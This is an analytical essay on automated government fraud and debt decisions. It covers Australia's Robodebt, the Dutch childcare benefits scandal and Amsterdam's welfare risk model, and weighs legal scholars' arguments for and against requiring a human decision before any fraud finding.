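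Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers for evidence and left claimants to find it. It also intended, in most cases, to remove the officer who read the file and talked to the claimant. According to the Royal Commission, the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement", and the predicted savings depended on doing so. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17.

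The plan responded to a real problem. The old process left some 280,000 mismatches a year unexamined, and some of them must have been overpayments. But the department had removed the steps that showed whether a mismatch was an overpayment, and claimants could not easily do those checks themselves because some employers had closed or would not help. At the start of the scheme, the department's website also told people they needed to keep payslips for only six months.

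Removing the officer and changing the rule were separate decisions. From July 2015, before the online system existed, officers handled 100,000 cases by hand under the new approach. They no longer asked employers for records, and if a claimant did not respond, they averaged her income. Like the Michigan examiners who followed the agency's logic trees, they reached the same result the software would have. The officers could still help people who telephoned because, as Glenn notes, they could listen to an explanation and guide the caller.

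### A million reviews and the settlements that followed

The scheme carried out about 1.15 million reviews, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's response. Not every review produced a debt. Roughly four-fifths of the reviews came after the beginning of 2017, when newspapers had already published many stories about wrong debts.

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. When Glenn investigated in 2017, officials gave him a false explanation of the earlier advice. He concluded that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department, but a debt could still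 be wrong if that information was only an annual total.

The government changed course only after two claimants went to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged data could not support a debt without further evidence. The department would have to show that the person had earned a consistent income over periods that exactly matched the employer's dates. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on the tax-office data. Shortly afterwards it settled the second case, known as Amato, and the court declared that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged income information that a debt existed.

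The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The court's declaration meant that averaging could not prove such debts, but some of these people had probably been overpaid. Ms D, for example, had tried and failed to enter her fortnightly earnings online. When staff used her payslips to recalculate her debt of A$2,203.24, she still owed A$332.21.

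The government settled a first class action in November 2020, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a second. A court approved the second settlement in June 2026, and SBS News (2026), in *Robodebt victims share in millions*, put the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The company that had funded the class action appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Under the government's plan, about 125,000 people were due compensation free of tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Parliament passed the necessary law in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the exemption from income tests, compensation could have reduced people's current benefits.

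The Royal Commission had also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson, of the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the scheme's development and later became prime minister. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

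The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people affected should have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the process works, and that independent experts should be able to examine the rules. The recommendation does not call for a person to decide each case before the agency raises a debt.

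### What the Dutch risk score did

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials used a risk score mainly to choose whom to check. Rules and officials determined how much parents had to repay and whether they were to blame, although accounts of the affair sometimes treat the score as the cause of everything that followed.

The Dutch tax authority's benefits division, Belastingdienst/Toeslagen, pays allowances for childcare, rent and health insurance in advance, based on what people report about their income and circumstances, and settles the account later. According to its staff instruction *Werkinstructie bepalen Opzet of Grove Schuld (OGS)* (2017), about one in three recipients have to repay some or all of an allowance. Owing money back was therefore common and was weak evidence that a parent had been dishonest.

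From 2013 the division used a risk-classification model to score each new application or change, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that the officials doing the checks received no information about why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and later fined the tax authority partly for using that indicator.

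A high score could also delay payments. While an official checked a new application or a change, the division could postpone its decision on the new amount, and the parent did not receive the new advance payments in the meantime. The Dutch state has argued that the score never caused this delay automatically, because an employee had to decide on it. But an official who does not know why the model selected a family has little basis for judging whether the suspicion is reasonable.

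Parents also came under scrutiny for reasons unrelated to the model. The government's internal auditor, Auditdienst Rijk, examined the records and reported in *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021) that several markers on people's files, including a watchlist and a label for families connected to particular fraud investigations, had led officials to demand more documents than usual. The division had no records showing that anyone had checked whether these markers, or the criteria in the risk models, complied with the law.

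### From a missing document to full repayment

Once officials had selected a family, the parents had to prove that they had used the childcare and paid for it, including the part of the cost that the allowance did not cover. If they could not account for the full cost, the division could reclaim the allowance for the entire year.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the allowance covers 75%, or €9,000. The parents should pay the other €3,000 but can document paying only €2,500. Under a proportionate approach, the division would have recognised costs of €11,500, allowed 75% of that, or €8,625, and reclaimed the difference of €375. Under its actual approach, it would have reclaimed all €9,000.

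The Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for these disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Its later review, *Verslag werkgroep juridische reflectie*, calls it the "all-or-nothing" line. The rule did not depend on the risk score. Families without a receipt would have lost a year's allowance even if the division had chosen them at random, but the score made the rule fall more heavily on the kinds of applicant that the model ranked as risky.

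### Intent or gross negligence

A parent who owed money could normally repay it in up to 24 equal instalments. If she could not afford them, she could ask for a personal payment plan, with instalments based on her means. After two years, the tax authority would stop actively collecting the rest, although it could still deduct money from some refunds for another three years.

She could not have such a plan if the debt had arisen from "opzet of grove schuld" (intent or gross negligence). Intent meant knowingly doing something wrong, or knowingly accepting a considerable chance of it. Gross negligence meant that she should reasonably have understood that her conduct could lead to too large an allowance. Auditdienst Rijk points out that such negligence need not be fraud. Because the label combined the two grounds, a parent could be given it without anyone having decided that she had lied.

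The label could still be ruinous. Under a personal plan, a parent who owed €9,000 and could afford €50 a month would pay €1,200 before active collection stopped. With the label, the same parent had to pay €375 a month.

The 2017 instruction from Belastingdienst/Toeslagen describes intent and gross negligence as a grey area that calls for thorough investigation, but tells staff not to request any information. Officials had to judge what a parent had known, or should have known, without asking the parent.

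The instruction used thresholds instead of the parent's explanation. A parent who had claimed for between 120 and 230 hours of childcare a month met the definition of intent or gross negligence if the claim was more than 40 hours too high for at least three months. An income difference of €10,000 in one year was also enough, as was €5,000 if it recurred over several years. A mother who claimed for 150 hours a month but used 105 for three months fell into the same category as someone who had invented a child. If she had used 115 hours, she would not have met the threshold. The size of a gap can be evidence, since people are more likely to notice a large mistake than a small one, but it doesn't show why the mistake happened.

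Staff did have to consider some innocent explanations under the instruction. They had to check whether the parent had moved and might have missed her post, whether the money had gone into her own account, and whether officials had recorded an incomplete reply from her as no reply. These checks were sensible, and Michigan's logic trees included nothing similar.

The model paragraphs that staff could copy into their decisions were less careful. One described a parent as seriously negligent because she had not answered requests for information. Another used the same description for a parent who had sent only some of the documents. A third, for parents who could not show that they had paid for childcare and had not paid their own contribution, described their conduct as "grove onachtzaamheid", or gross carelessness. The instruction equates this term with intent, but the official definition quoted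 by Auditdienst Rijk classes it as gross negligence. The difference mattered because staff had to make sure that anyone found to have acted with intent was in the tax authority's fraud-signalling database.

Some of these paragraphs also used pre-filled answers as grounds for blame. The division renewed allowances automatically each year, using the details already on file. In one example, it had calculated a parent's allowance from 2010 to 2013 using the income she gave at the start. Her income had risen, and the paragraph described her as seriously negligent because she had not reported the change. She did have a duty to report it, but as with Robodebt, the agency had carried a figure forward itself and then treated the person's failure to correct it as evidence against her.

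### How far the label followed from the size of the debt

The collection office used debt thresholds to keep its workload manageable. It normally granted a personal plan for debts below the threshold and checked larger ones for intent or gross negligence. The periods below come from Auditdienst Rijk and cover childcare debts.

| Period | Threshold | What happened above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 4 February 2016 | €1,500 | Assessment |
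| 5 to 9 February 2016 | €5,000 for one year, or €20,000 in total | Assessment |
| 10 to 22 February 2016 | €3,000 for one year | Label without assessment |
| 23 February 2016 to 7 November 2019 | €10,000 for one year | Assessment |

For most of the period, the size of a debt determined whether an official considered the label, not whether the parent received it. The thresholds were not strict, and the auditor found labels on debts below €1,500. There are few records from before February 2016, so the early rows rely heavily on what staff remembered.

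In February 2016, the office had a backlog of requests. For 13 days, its managers had staff presume that people with larger debts were to blame and send them a letter without further investigation or reasons. The same applied to people who owed €5,000 or more in other allowances. Officials labelled about 990 people this way, and for about 920 of them, the only explanation on file was a reference to the managers' decision. On February 16, while the practice was still running, the managers asked staff to have technical specialists check any plans for speeding up work and to make sure the plans did not disadvantage the public.

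People rather than an algorithm were responsible for those 920 labels, with some making the decision and others carrying it out. Assessments at other times did not guarantee much either. Under the 2017 instruction, an assessment could depend on the size of a gap in hours or income. The auditor found that many of the staff handling these requests were new or temporary and knew little about debt collection, and it found no internal checks on whether they followed the procedures.

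Software did impose a similar presumption on people who sought help with their debts. A debt counsellor would ask the tax authority for a statement of what a client owed, and from March 2015 a program prepared and sent these statements. If the debt exceeded a limit, the program added that the authority would not cooperate, on the grounds that the person had acted culpably or in bad faith. The limit started at €3,000, rose to €7,500 in April and reached €10,000 in June. Staff did not have to assess debts above it. The client and her counsellor could ask the authority to reconsider the refusal, but otherwise it stood. The program thus made a default finding of fault based on the size of the debt, without using the risk-classification model. By 2021 the authority had begun to analyse about 400,000 of these letters.

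From November 2019, officials stopped assessing new requests for intent or gross negligence unless the parent had already received a final penalty for an offence or was facing prosecution. The government also offered parents who had wrongly received the label compensation equal to 30% of the sum they had to repay. The repayment could stand, because a parent might owe the money without having been at fault. Officials could not always work out why a parent had received the label.

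### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer score

Amsterdam later tried to build a risk score that avoided the problems of the national one. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe this attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city's model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use nationality, gender or age. Applications with high scores went to an investigator and were not automatically refused.

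The first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. The developers adjusted the training data to correct this, and in 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. In that trial, it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often instead. It also did no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

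## The case for automatic decisions with a right of appeal

An agency could write better rules, test its software, let the software decide and offer a hearing to anyone who objects. The failures in Michigan and Australia do not rule out this arrangement or prove that a person should decide every case. Several American legal scholars defend parts of it. They write mostly about machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past cases, whereas people wrote Michigan's logic trees and Robodebt's averaging rule. Some of the scholars' arguments therefore apply to fixed rules better than others.

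### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks what could justify a right to have a person decide one's case. Because people design and train all the software that makes such decisions, he takes the right to mean human judgment after the software has classified someone. He considers accuracy, the person's interest in taking part, the state's duty to give reasons, and wider effects on society, and concludes that none of them supports a general right.

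His argument about accuracy matters most for fraud. He argues that American due process requires a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, not a correct decision in every case. He thinks software often makes fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, and that adding a human reviewer can make the results worse. In one study he cites, probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate overall. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from sentencing guidelines, the disparities between judges almost doubled in some jurisdictions.

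Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the mistakes but also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which is 38, leaving 58 wrong decisions. In the hypothetical system described earlier, 900 of 1,000 fraud findings were wrong. At the same rates, the reviewer would correct 540 of those mistakes and add four. Huq's objection to reviewers therefore depends on the software already being accurate, and he accepts that many government systems are "highly flawed".

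The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. It took one conscientious person to discover the mistake. Huq replies that people with bad claims would also use a right to human review, and that reviewers could not easily tell them from people with good ones. Wealth or education might also be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the claim. Correcting cases one at a time might delay repairs to the system, so he would rather spend the money on audits. He defends letting software decide but has little faith in individual appeals.

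Huq suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. This minimum is undemanding because it sets no maximum error rate. Huq also wants the software to respect due process, privacy and equality, but his article leaves the details for later work.

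Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. A claimant might find it more humiliating to be judged by a stranger in a hurry than to receive an impersonal result. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the European version of the right has delivered neither accuracy nor dignity, and calls for other legal mechanisms to foster human agency.

### Coglianese and Lehr on hearings and error rates

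Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, give appeals a larger role. They use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about ending disability benefits. The test weighs what the person could lose, the risk of a wrongful loss and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. Software does not change what the person could lose, but it can reduce costs and, if it works well, mistakes. They conclude that due process does not rule out automated decisions in general. But they concede that an earlier case, *Goldberg v. Kelly*, might rule them out for state welfare benefits, because it gave recipients the right to appear before the official deciding whether to end their payments.

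Past cases give a rough guide to the error rates courts will tolerate. The Supreme Court accepted a rate of 3.3% in *Mathews*, and a lower court later accepted 4.4%. Courts have found rates of about 50% or more too high. The cases in between are inconsistent. One opinion called 18.96% a "slight" risk, while another treated 11.67% as a high one. Coglianese and Lehr expect courts to accept software with an error rate below 5%.

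How the agency measures that rate matters a great deal. The *Mathews* figure was the number of reversals as a share of all decisions, including those nobody appealed. By the same measure, the 48 reversals in the earlier hypothetical give an error rate of only 4.8%. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that reversal rates understate error. Machine learning allows a better measure because developers can test a model on cases with known outcomes before anyone uses it.

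A logic tree does not come with such a figure. To get one, an agency would have to investigate a sample of cases thoroughly and compare the results with the software's. It would have to do the same for a machine-learning model that detects fraud, because testing the model against old default findings would show only whether it could reproduce them.

Coglianese and Lehr also suggest a delay between the software's decision and any loss, so that people can ask for a hearing first. They want neutral experts to examine the system too, because few claimants or lawyers could find a flaw in a statistical model.

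### Five arguments for deciding automatically

Huq's and Coglianese and Lehr's articles, with related work, support five arguments:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Like cases deserve like results. Officials differ, while software applies the same rule to every file. | Software treats people more equally. |
| Auditing | An outsider can run a rule on thousands of test cases, but cannot do this with an official's judgment. | Faults in software are easier to find and fix. |
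| Speed | Delay harms people who are waiting for an answer. Software decides faster than staff can. | Automatic decisions reduce that harm. |
| Human error | Officials make mistakes and have prejudices. Well-tested software can do better. | An agency should use whichever makes fewer mistakes. |
| Effort | Staff time is limited, and many people do not dispute the result. | Staff should concentrate on the cases people contest. |

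Consistency favors automatic decisions only if the rule is good, because software applies a bad rule just as consistently. Robodebt's averaging treated everyone alike and still produced false debts. Auditing is the natural remedy, and it is easier for a fixed rule than for a complicated statistical model. Anyone who could read the averaging rule could have found its flaw with simple arithmetic.

*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) reports that Nevada wanted to cut the time for a ruling on an unemployment appeal from three hours to five minutes. Software would recommend a decision based on the hearing transcript and documents, and a human referee would review it. If the five minutes include the review, the referee would hardly have time to read the evidence. A defender of automation could fairly argue that such a review adds little and that the time would be better spent on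 full hearings for fewer people.

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that agencies should compare software with the existing human process, whose faults are easy to forget, and adopt it only where it is demonstrably better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that algorithms generally forecast better than people, although people often prefer a human decision-maker anyway. Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that this line of argument is far too optimistic about decisions concerning people. Predictions about fraud are also harder to check, because researchers may never learn whether a claimant lied, whereas they can eventually learn whether a released prisoner reoffended. Success at forecasting is therefore weak evidence that software would be better at finding fraud.

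Automatic decisions let an agency concentrate staff time on the cases people dispute. An agency with 10,000 cases and 5,000 hours of staff time can spend half an hour on each case. If software decides them all and 1,000 people object, staff can spend five hours on each objection. That is much better for those 1,000 people, but whether it is better overall depends on whether the people with good answers are the ones who object, which Huq himself doubts.

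### What a missed deadline is supposed to justify

These savings are possible because the default outcome lets the agency close a case when nobody replies. Suppose a reply would take a claimant an hour, which she values at $20, and the penalty is $2,000. Replying is worthwhile if she thinks it has more than a 1% chance of sparing her the penalty. If she stays silent, the agency might infer that she has no good answer. Or it might say only that she had a fair chance to answer and must accept the result, without judging whether she lied.

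American civil courts regularly hold people to a result because they failed to respond. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court clerk "must enter the party's default", under Rule 55 in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. If the claim is for a definite sum, the clerk can also enter judgment, according to Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), so no judge has to weigh the evidence. In a tax case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a magistrate judge recommended judgment for $512,521 against a man who had never answered the government's complaint. Its allegations were "deemed admitted" because he had not responded.

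Default judgment is the best precedent for a default finding, but the courts attach safeguards to it. In the tax case, the government did not at first qualify for judgment by the clerk because it had not cited the provisions needed to calculate the debt. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma's *Requesting Default Judgment* tells plaintiffs suing an individual to swear that the defendant is not a child, mentally incompetent or serving in the military. Under the part of the rule that USLegal reproduces, a judge who receives a case can demand evidence for any allegation and can set a default aside for good cause. The same rule forbids a default judgment against the United States unless the party suing proves its case with evidence. Michigan did not give claimants this protection when they failed to respond.

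The analogy to default judgment also depends on what the person who failed to respond had been told. A defendant who ignores a complaint can be treated as admitting it because the complaint states what the plaintiff says he did. Michigan's questionnaire contained no specific accusation for a claimant to admit. An agency could fix this by stating the accusation in its letter, but it would still be both the accuser and the decision-maker, whereas a court clerk has no stake in the result.

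### The conditions for a fair default

On this view, a default is fair only if the person could easily have answered. The notice has to reach her, and an unopened message in an online account is poor evidence that it did. It also has to state what the agency thinks she did, the evidence for it, and what will happen if she does not reply. Otherwise she cannot judge whether replying is worth the trouble. In the example above, a claimant who mistook the letter for a routine survey would see no reason to spend the hour replying.

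Replying also has to be easy. If the same claimant needed 20 hours to track down old payslips, replying would cost her $400 and be worthwhile only if she thought her chance of success was above 20%. An innocent person who distrusted the agency might reasonably give up.

The agency must also know how often the software is wrong, and it should measure mistakes about fraud separately from mistakes about overpayment. *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review on Huq's article, calls for repeated audits after the initial testing, which would catch faults that appear when the rules or the data change. Finally, the person should lose nothing to penalties, benefit deductions or seized tax refunds until the time for appeal has passed. Because even good notices sometimes fail to reach people, the person also needs a way to reopen the case later, as a defendant in court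 can.

Michigan did not meet most of these conditions, so its record is weak evidence about a system that met them all. But meeting them takes staff time to trace people, answer their calls and investigate test cases, and the expense reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

### Whether software can find intent

Huq would not use software for "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", or where there is nothing measurable for it to predict. He also separates predictions from findings about the past that assign responsibility. In his example, a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees it has a different kind of evidence, because what she sees depends on what the screen is showing.

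If 90% of people with a certain data mismatch have lied, that is a good reason to check a claimant with the same mismatch. But the figure would be 90% whether or not she lied, so a penalty based on it would give her no reason to be honest. Huq does not think this problem justifies a general right to a human decision, partly because software can also use evidence about individuals and partly because governments mostly use machine learning for predictions. He accepts, though, that software may be unsuitable when the central purpose of a decision is to assign blame. Fraud determinations assign blame, so his argument against a general right is weakest for them.

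The best reply to the objection that software cannot judge intent is that officials also infer what people knew from what they did, and an agency could write down in advance which inferences it will accept. For example, a rule might apply only if a claimant reported no earnings for 12 weeks in a row, payroll records show that she was paid in each of those weeks, and she had previously reported wages from the same employer correctly. The agency would send her this evidence and accuse her of knowingly making false reports. If she received the letter and did not answer, the software would record a finding of fraud based on the evidence about her own conduct, and her silence would count only as a failure to contradict that evidence.

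This reply works for a small group of cases, and an official with the same file would probably reach the same result in most of them. The remaining risk is an innocent explanation that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee, such as someone else using the claimant's identity to work or filing the reports in her name. An alert official might notice a clue in the file, while the software would check only what the rule specified. Washington's requirement that fraud "cannot be presumed" is also a legal obstacle, since a rule that always infers intent from the same pattern looks much like a presumption. Even so, such a rule would be far safer than the ones Michigan used. Weekly payroll records, for instance, would have cleared Nora Beck.

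## The case for a human decision before any finding

Supporters of human decisions argue that an agency should not call anyone a fraud until an official has examined the evidence and concluded that the person lied. Even a rule that relies on weekly payroll records could label an innocent claimant a fraud, and supporters argue that no rule can foresee every such case. They give several reasons, not all of which require a person to act before the finding.

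### Rules, standards and discretion

Much of the case comes from Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law review article about the software that American agencies used to run benefits and other programs. Citron distinguishes rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, fixes the result in advance, while a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to judge the circumstances afterwards. Software applies rules, because its programmers have already decided what follows from each set of facts. An agency that automates a standard therefore turns it into a rule, perhaps without telling anyone. Michigan did this when its logic trees tested whether a claimant had replied in time instead of whether she had meant to mislead the agency.

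Citron prefers automation where consistency matters more than discretion, or where officials' prejudices are a greater danger than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But she would not automate a policy that lets people plead extenuating circumstances, since programmers cannot anticipate them all, and she thinks automation is inappropriate where the law provides that a decision-maker "may" do something.

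If the law says an agency "may" impose a penalty, someone has to consider whether it should. Software that imposes the penalty every time skips that choice, and a review on request restores it only for people who ask for one. On this argument, a person must therefore act first. But the discretion may concern only the penalty, in which case the argument does not show that a person must decide whether the claimant lied. The argument does not apply if the law fixes the penalty for fraud.

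Citron's account of software is also dated. A language model can read a claimant's letter and weigh her explanation without a programmer having decided the result in advance, and Nevada planned to use software in roughly this way for unemployment appeals. This makes it harder to argue that software cannot apply a standard. The point about discretion still holds, because a legislature that gives a choice to an official does not thereby authorize a program to make it.

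### The Taxpayer Advocate's proposal

The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025) proposes requiring an employee of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the U.S. tax agency, to decide, and a supervisor to approve, every negligence penalty. The Advocate leads an independent office within the IRS and recommends changes in the law to Congress every year.

The IRS charges a penalty of 20% of the tax that a person underpaid through negligence or disregard of the rules. Negligence includes failing to make a reasonable attempt to comply, so a careless taxpayer can be negligent without committing fraud. A supervisor normally has to approve a penalty in writing, but the tax code makes an exception for penalties that a computer calculates automatically. The IRS relies on this exception in its Automated Underreporter program, which compares tax returns with reports from employers, banks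 and others. If someone appears to have left out income for a second year in a row, the software proposes a negligence penalty.

The Advocate objects that an employee needs to consider what the taxpayer was thinking, what she did to comply and why. The software checks only whether the reported income appears on the return, so it cannot detect whether the bank sent its form to an old address or made a mistake on it. IRS lawyers have advised that the penalty is appropriate "in the absence of any other evidence" pointing away from negligence, but the software doesn't check for such evidence, so every case it flags appears to meet that condition.

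A supervisor does have to approve the penalty if the taxpayer responds to the notice. The Advocate points out that people fail to respond for many reasons. They may have moved, put the letter aside and missed the deadline, or accepted the extra tax without realizing they had to reply to avoid the penalty. Suppose a woman's bank sends two years of interest statements to her old address, and she leaves the interest off both returns. The IRS writes that she owes another $500 in tax for the second year and proposes a $100 penalty. She agrees about the tax, pays it and sees no reason to write back, so nobody at the IRS has to ask why she left out the interest.

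The IRS rejected a similar recommendation from the National Taxpayer Advocate's 2020 report, according to the Advocate's *Accuracy-Related Penalty Under IRC § 6662(b)(1) and (b)(2)*. The IRS maintained that its computer-assessed penalties follow current law and "sound tax administration". The tax code exempts these penalties from supervisory approval, and a 2020 Tax Court decision had applied that exemption. The IRS also cited a regulation that treats omitted income as a strong sign of negligence, and concluded that its staff did not need to discuss other facts with the taxpayer first. The Advocate answered that a single sign was not enough, and recorded the recommendation as not adopted.

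The IRS has a good legal argument, which is why the Advocate is asking Congress to change the law. Its practical argument is also reasonable for negligence, because someone who twice omits income that a bank has reported may well have been careless. That argument is much weaker for fraud, because carelessness would explain the same omission without any lie.

The Advocate has become slightly more cautious about what computers can do. In the 2025 version of her proposal, *Require an Employee to Determine and a Supervisor to Approve All Negligence Penalties*, she wrote that a computer "cannot perform this analysis". In the same passage of the 2026 version, she writes that she believes a computer cannot do so accurately, though her summary keeps the unqualified claim. The cautious claim is easier to defend because officials also have to infer what people were thinking, so the issue is whether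 they do it better than computers.

The argument from intent supports a human decision before a fraud finding when the evidence could point to either a lie or a mistake. The argument is weaker when the file contains no evidence of what the claimant knew. An employee cannot supply that evidence by reading the file, so the correct result is that the agency has not shown fraud, which software could also conclude.

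### What Congress has done

Congress does not appear to have acted on the negligence proposal. The Advocate lists matching bills for several of her other recommendations but none for this one. In December 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* (2025), which would require a supervisor to approve a penalty before the IRS first writes to the taxpayer about it. That would make it harder for staff to threaten a penalty as a bargaining tactic, but the bill keeps the exception for automatic penalties.

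The Senate has unanimously passed a larger package, the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, but the House had not yet acted in early October, according to *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House* (Erb, 2026). On December 4, *Imagine a New Taxpayer Experience* (Jennings, 2026) still described Congress as working toward reform. A March summary, *The Taxpayer Assistance and Services Act* (2026), describes a section that would settle when supervisors must approve certain penalties and would also require their approval for bans on claiming tax credits. The summary does not mention ending the exception for negligence.

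### Correcting a payment and accusing someone

The Advocate thinks automatic decisions are justifiable for mechanical penalties, such as those for filing or paying late. Together with penalties for bad checks, these made up more than 98% of the 43.5 million income tax penalties that the IRS imposed on individuals, estates and trusts in fiscal 2024.

The Advocate also accepts that the IRS can correct some clear mistakes, such as bad addition, without its usual procedure. If the taxpayer objects within 60 days, the IRS must cancel the correction and use the ordinary procedure if it still wants the money. A taxpayer who doesn't object in time loses the chance to go to the Tax Court before the IRS adds the sum to the bill. The Advocate would limit some of these corrections to cases where the IRS has reliable government data, has searched its own records for an explanation and has clearly described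 the discrepancy. In November 2025 the President signed a law, based on one of her earlier recommendations, that makes the notices of these corrections clearer.

The Advocate, however, would never allow the IRS to impose two-year bans on tax credits automatically, as it now does in some cases, because the law does not permit a ban for an innocent mistake or even for negligence. Someone who claims the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for people on low wages, with reckless or intentional disregard of the rules loses it for two years. For fraud, they lose it for ten years. Both bans apply even if they fully qualify in those years. Among people who received notice of a two-year ban in 2024, the credit that the IRS had disallowed averaged 26% of their income.

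Suppose a mother wrongly claims a $3,000 credit but would qualify for the same amount in each later year. A correction costs her $3,000 that she was never owed. A ban also costs her credits she would otherwise be owed, worth $6,000 over two years or $30,000 over ten.

Such a penalty justifies demanding more evidence, but it doesn't follow that a person would judge the accusation better than software. An agency could instead obtain weekly payroll records or adopt a higher standard of proof. Severity matters more in combination with the argument from intent, because when the records fit both a lie and a mistake, a severe penalty makes a wrong guess more harmful.

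### Facts the form does not ask for

Citron points out that software with a fixed set of answers makes people guess which one fits them. If a claimant leaves something out because no question prompted her to mention it, a hearing officer will later find no record of it. The questions can also be wrong. In Colorado, benefits software required caseworkers to ask homeless food stamp applicants whether they were "beggars", although neither federal nor state policy called for this.

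Better questions would solve only part of the problem. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that every rule derived from data has exceptions, and that decision-makers usually cannot identify them in advance. If they could, they would correct the rule. The same reasoning applies to rules that people write by hand. Testing can show that a rule rarely fails, but not whether it will fail for the next claimant.

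Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess disabled people at home and used an algorithm instead. Calo and Citron (2021) recount in *The Automated Administrative State* that the algorithm reduced one amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". A visiting nurse would have seen that he had none because of the amputation.

But the nurse had the patient in front of her, while an employee who reviews Nora Beck's case sees only a file. The employee might notice that Beck's claim began in the sixth week of the quarter, realize that Beck could have earned all the wages before then, and phone the employer. If she has two minutes and no authority to phone, she may notice only the mismatch the software found. This argument therefore requires a reviewer who can ask questions before the finding, not just read the file again.

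Claimants who reply often know what is unusual about their cases, so a box for writing in their own words and access to a person on request might be enough for them. Once an official has noticed a problem like Beck's, the agency can program the software to check the dates of every claim. Later claimants would benefit without anyone reading their files.

### Someone who can explain the finding

When claimants took Arkansas to court over its home-care system, officials admitted that they did not know how it worked. The algorithm's designers and the software vendors could not or would not explain it either. Calo and Citron argue that this undermines the reason for having agencies, which legislatures give power because they are supposed to have expertise and respond flexibly to complicated problems. An agency that cannot explain its decisions has given up much of that expertise. Calo and Citron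 would still let agencies use technology that strengthens their expertise and flexibility.

Citron's remedies mostly concern the system and the hearing, and would not require a human decision before every finding. She wants software to keep an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each step and the employees who entered the facts. Independent experts would write hypothetical cases to test the program. Hearing officers would receive training about automation bias and would have to explain in detail how much they had relied on the computer.

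She also wants courts to change how they count the cost of examining software. Under the *Mathews* test, a judge might refuse to require a $30,000 expert analysis for a claimant who stands to lose $1,500. But if the expert finds a flaw that would have cost 400 people that amount each, the analysis protects $600,000. Correcting the code once helps everyone who comes later, whereas the agency has to pay a human decision-maker again for each case.

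An agency could become much more answerable without having a person decide every case first, by making a named official responsible for each rule and giving claimants someone who can explain and reverse a result. But an audit trail can't justify a finding if the rule behind it is unsound. In Michigan, a perfect audit trail would have confirmed that a claimant missed her deadline, and no official could have used it to explain why the agency believed she had lied.

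### A right to contest

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right, modeled on due process, to challenge decisions made by artificial intelligence. American proposals had concentrated on regulating whole systems, for instance through audits, and the individual right would add to such regulation. *Challenging the Machine* defines contestability as a person's right to know why the government is making a decision and to challenge it in a way that suits her capacities and circumstances. An online form would not meet that definition for someone who cannot use it.

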